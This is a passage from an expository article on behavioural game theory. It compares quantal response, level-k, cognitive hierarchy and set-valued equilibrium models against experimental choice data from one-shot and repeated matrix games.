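S equilibrium beat the simplest versions of the rival models. Logit QRE had one λ for all players, and level-k players above level 0 never made a mistake. More flexible versions have existed since the 1990s and usually predict better, but most of them would still have failed in g2 and in the game with identical strategies.

### Combining noise with wrong beliefs

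Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, replaces the exact best replies of level-k with logit responses. Level 0 still randomises, level 1 responds noisily to level 0, and level 2 to level 1. Level 2 may misjudge how noisy level 1 is. The model therefore has three λs, plus two parameters for the shares of the levels.

That misjudgement can reverse a prediction. In the running game, a level-2 player with λ = 5 who thinks level 1 has the same λ expects level 1 to play A 92% of the time, and so plays A 2% of the time. If the player instead thinks level 1 has a λ of 1, they expect level 1 to play A 62% of the time and play A themselves 66% of the time.

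In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, players respond to a mixture of all lower levels and correctly anticipate how noisy those levels' choices are. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, the model has only two parameters, λ and the average level τ.

Noisy introspection, which Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed in 2004, replaces levels with a chain of beliefs. A player responds noisily to a belief about what others will do, that belief is a noisy response to a belief about others' beliefs, and so on. The model divides λ by a fixed number at each step, so reasoning gets noisier until the starting point no longer matters. With λ = 5 for the choice and a divisor of 5, it predicts a 72% share for A in the running game. A symmetric regular QRE can predict at most 67%, because it requires beliefs to be correct.

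Heterogeneous QRE keeps correct beliefs but gives each player a different λ. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) define a truncated version, in which players don't imagine that others can be much more responsive to payoffs than they are. They prove that cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of this version. In their experiments, the models fitted most games about equally well, but there were clear signs in some games that players underestimated each other.

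Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium moves the noise from choices to beliefs. Players best reply exactly, but to beliefs that vary at random around the true frequencies.

### Failures that extra noise can't repair

In g2, where 88% of choices were B, the argument against regular QRE also rules out nearly all of these models. It doesn't need correct beliefs, only that players respond noisily to payoffs and expect others to do the same. As long as level 0 randomises evenly, quantal level-k, quantal cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and both versions of heterogeneous QRE all predict at least as much Y as B. (The argument still depends on the exact tie in the payoffs.)

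Noisy beliefs close only a little of the gap. A player should choose B if they think R is more likely than Y, and Y if they think Y is more likely than R. If beliefs were scattered evenly around the observed 6% for both R and Y, about half of the players would choose B.

A different assumption about level-0 players fits the data much better. Suppose they pick whatever would pay most if the opponent made the same choice. R and B would each pay 100 and Y would pay 40, so level-0 players divide their choices evenly between R and B. Against that split, B earns 100 and the other two earn 90, so level-1 players choose B. In a cognitive hierarchy, players at all higher levels also choose B, because they still expect some R from level 0. In level-k, level-2 players expect only B, and against B, Y pays just as much as B. With 12% of players at level 0, the cognitive hierarchy predicts 6% R and 94%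 B, close to what participants did. But a researcher could also have assumed that level-0 players choose the option with the best worst-case payoff, which is Y.

The clones in g7 are just as hard to explain. R and B earn the same under any belief, so every logit responder uses them equally often, whatever their level or λ. Participants chose R 65% of the time and B 29%. Level-0 players would have to produce the whole 36-point gap, so they would need to make up at least 36% of players. Noisy belief equilibrium can fit the gap only through a rule for breaking ties. Gui and Taşkesen's model can produce clone effects, but they acknowledge that it can't be refuted if the researcher may freely choose players' beliefs about payoff noise. It becomes testable when those beliefs fix the distribution of each strategy's noise and leave open only how the noise is related across strategies.

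Games with near-clones are easier to fit. In g8, suppose that 57% of players almost always choose Y, the better option, 22% can't tell R from Y but avoid B, and 21% choose at random. Together they would choose R 18% of the time, B 7% and Y 75%, almost exactly as participants did. Heterogeneous QRE can produce such a mixture if B is clearly worse than the near-clones.

Even if λ varies across players, logit QRE can't make B the most common choice in the "no logit" game, followed by R and then Y. In that region, B's payoff advantage over R is more than 21 times R's advantage over Y, so a player responsive enough to distinguish R from Y rarely chooses either. The gap between the shares of R and Y is therefore at most 1.7 percentage points for any λ, and averaging over players can't raise that limit. But logit players choose R more often than Y only if R earns more, which requires the gap to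 exceed a twentieth of B's share, or 2.5 points when B's share is one half. A closer calculation rules out the rest of the region too. Goeree and Louis's evidence against logit QRE in this game therefore also counts against its heterogeneous version.

The quantal models are more flexible in the paired games because their predictions depend on the size of payoffs as well as their order. In G2, plain level-k needed 60% of players at level 0 because only level-0 players choose R. Under quantal level-k, some of the R choices can be mistakes by higher-level players, and the predicted rate of mistakes can be higher in G2 than in G3.

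In g10, where level-1 players prefer R, a stronger level-k model would still fit poorly. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate from other experiments that 32% of players are at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. With these shares, at most 58% of players would choose B, even if everyone at levels 0 and 2 did. The observed share was 89%.

The richer models do much better with beliefs. In all thirteen games, participants underestimated how often others made the most common choice. Truncated QRE predicts errors of this kind, and quantal level-k allows them. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a λ of 0.16 for level-1 players, but found that level-2 players act as if level-1 players had a λ of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues found an average precision of 9.28 for players' own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from others. Both sets of estimates come from choices alone, so the way people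 report beliefs can't explain them. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that the level-2 players in their data may instead be allowing for some level-0 opponents.

### First encounters

A defender of level-k can also object that the thirteen-game experiment tested the model on the wrong data. Level-k is meant to describe play in unfamiliar games, but Goeree and García-Pola gave feedback after every round, pooled all seven or fifteen rounds, and didn't analyse the first round separately.

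This matters most in g10. R accounted for 8% of the 240 choices, or about 19. All sixteen participants could have chosen R in the first round, as level-k predicts, and then switched to B. The pooled data show that level-k describes fifteen rounds with feedback badly, but they don't test its prediction for the first round.

Analysing the first rounds now would not settle much, because they contain only 157 choices, and just eight each in several games. A fair test of level-k would have many people play many games once each, without feedback, and take the model's parameters from other experiments. The later rounds would provide a fair test of QRE as a theory of experienced play.

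Külpmann and Kuzmics ran a test of the first kind in *Comparing Theories of One-Shot Play Out of Treatment*. At the University of Warwick, 147 people played 20 two-strategy games once each, without learning anything about their opponents' choices. The researchers took the parameters from Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates and the degree of risk aversion from earlier studies of lottery choices.

In the running game, which was one of those tested, 63% of participants chose A. Nine other games had the same structure but different payoffs, and in some, players also earned something if both chose B. The table's last column gives the root-mean-square error over these ten games, in percentage points, calculated from the rounded shares and predictions that Külpmann and Kuzmics list.

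| | A, prize of 2 | A, prize of 10 | Error, ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | 63% | 84% | – |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, risk-averse | 57% | 70% | 8.7 |
| Nash equilibrium, risk-averse | 57% | 73% | 9.4 |
| Logit QRE | 54% | 71% | 11.3 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 66% | 66% | 11.9 |
| Noisy introspection | 52% | 66% | 11.9 |
| Quantal level-k | 55% | 79% | 12.6 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 52% | 62% | 12.6 |
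| Level-k | 53% | 53% | 15.1 |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 16.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 67% | 91% | 20.6 |

The timing objection doesn't explain plain level-k's poor predictions here. Plain level-k predicts the same play whether the prize is 2 or 10, but participants chose A much more often when the prize was larger. Logit QRE predicted play in these games significantly better than level-k, even though participants had no experience of them. Allowing for risk aversion improved Nash equilibrium's predictions more than adding noise improved level-k's.

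The other ten observations came from lopsided versions of matching pennies, with each participant playing both roles. Among the models without risk aversion, QRE and quantal level-k did best for the player with the lopsided payoffs. For the other player, risk-averse Nash equilibrium did better than nearly every other model. Külpmann and Kuzmics conclude that no theory is best everywhere.

### Contests over hundreds of games

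Two-strategy games can't show how people rank inferior options, and twenty games is a small sample. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models on 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games in ten studies, most with three strategies per player. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, predicted choices in the remaining tenth, and repeated this with the games divided differently. Each model's score was the probability it gave to people's actual choices in the games left out.

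In 82% of the games, at least one person chose a strategy that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, and a single such choice makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a share of random choices to Nash equilibrium so that they could compare it with the other models, and the best-fitting share was well over half.

QRE and level-k each predicted better on about half of the individual datasets, and level-k predicted better on the pooled data. Quantal level-k generally outperformed both, which suggests that noisy responses and limited reasoning are separate features of behaviour. The table shows, as a power of ten, how many times more likely the pooled data were under each model than under random guessing.

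| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k, level 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy, no noise | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k, original version | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson levels | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k, three levels, flexible beliefs about noise | 7 | 113.5 |

A one-point difference means that the data were ten times as likely. The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy beats the original quantal level-k with three fewer parameters, and Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend it for predicting first encounters. (For the cognitive hierarchy without noise, their introduction puts τ between 0.51 and 0.59, but their detailed analysis puts it between 0.70 and 0.76.)

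Later model comparisons suggest that level 0 deserves more attention. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) gave level-0 players a mixture of simple rules, such as seeking the highest possible payoff, avoiding the lowest, or choosing a fair outcome. In randomly generated three-strategy games, this improved predictions more than switching between QRE and quantal cognitive hierarchy did. Adding such players to QRE also gave better estimates of what participants valued.

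Neural networks can learn a level 0 from data, but the learned version may be strategic. GameNet, a 2016 network, feeds its own version of level 0 into a model of strategic reasoning. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that GameNet's level 0 can itself predict an opponent's likely move and respond to it, so it isn't really level 0. Their alternative first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to a single number, such as their sum or difference. The network then can't both predict an opponent's choice from the opponent's payoffs and respond to it using the player's own payoffs.

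ElementaryNet and GameNet were tested on 366 games and 26,553 choices from twelve studies, using squared error. Without any strategic reasoning, ElementaryNet did worse than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model. Adding one level of noisy replies brought it even with GameNet, but adding more made it worse, possibly because of overfitting. People in these games seem to reason strategically, but a model that adds one step of strategic reasoning to a good description of simple habits can predict their choices about as well as the less restricted GameNet.

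Zhu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 2,416 two-strategy games. The level-k model with 96% completeness gained only one more point when a neural network also set the mix of levels. The comparison provides little evidence about QRE, since the behavioural models they estimated were all variants of quantal level-k.

### How a set could enter such a contest

All these contests score models on the probabilities they predict, which M and S equilibrium don't supply. One solution is to use a one-parameter subset of their predictions. Goeree and García-Pola did this with their ε-perfect model, which nearly always predicted held-out games better than logit QRE. However, only thirteen games were available, and participants had feedback.

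The slice does much worse on Külpmann and Kuzmics's ten games. The median ε that Goeree and García-Pola estimated for the model is about 0.07. At that value, its predictions are identical to those of Nash equilibrium in all ten games, and its error is 20.6 points. Choosing the best ε with hindsight, 0.58, lowers the error to 11.6 points, which is still slightly worse than logit QRE with a λ taken from other experiments. People who have never seen a game evidently choose inferior options far more often than people who have played it for fifteen rounds.

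Another option is to predict the midpoint of the M equilibrium set. For symmetric play in these games, the set runs from one half to the Nash share of A. The midpoint has an error of 11.8 points, about the same as cognitive hierarchy or noisy introspection, and requires no parameters.

M equilibrium gets a Selten score of 0.45, since its range contains seven of the ten averages and covers a quarter of the line on average. A rule that ignores payoffs and always predicts between 50 and 75% A gets the same score. S equilibrium with ε = 1/6, the best single value in the thirteen-game experiment, contains none of the averages, although four are close enough for sampling error to explain the difference. With ε = 0.8, its score is 0.49. The value of 1/6 came from scoring experienced individuals one at a time, so it was unlikely to fit the average of 147 beginners.

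A researcher could also average the likelihood over all the points in a set, which penalises large sets, but the penalty is too small when there are many choices per game. Over the ten games, M equilibrium's log-likelihood is about 62 points better than random choice, but a theory that allows any share from 0 to 100% does almost as well, at 61. Logit QRE gets 44. With 147 choices in a game, being free to match the observed share raises the log-likelihood by much more than the penalty for a wide range lowers it.

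Researchers should therefore either pick one point per game from a set-valued theory's predictions before the test, or score the theory on hits and area against rivals whose predictions have also been widened into regions. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 142 games would suit the second approach. Researchers could set ε using some of the games and score the theory on the rest, with quantal cognitive hierarchy as the benchmark.
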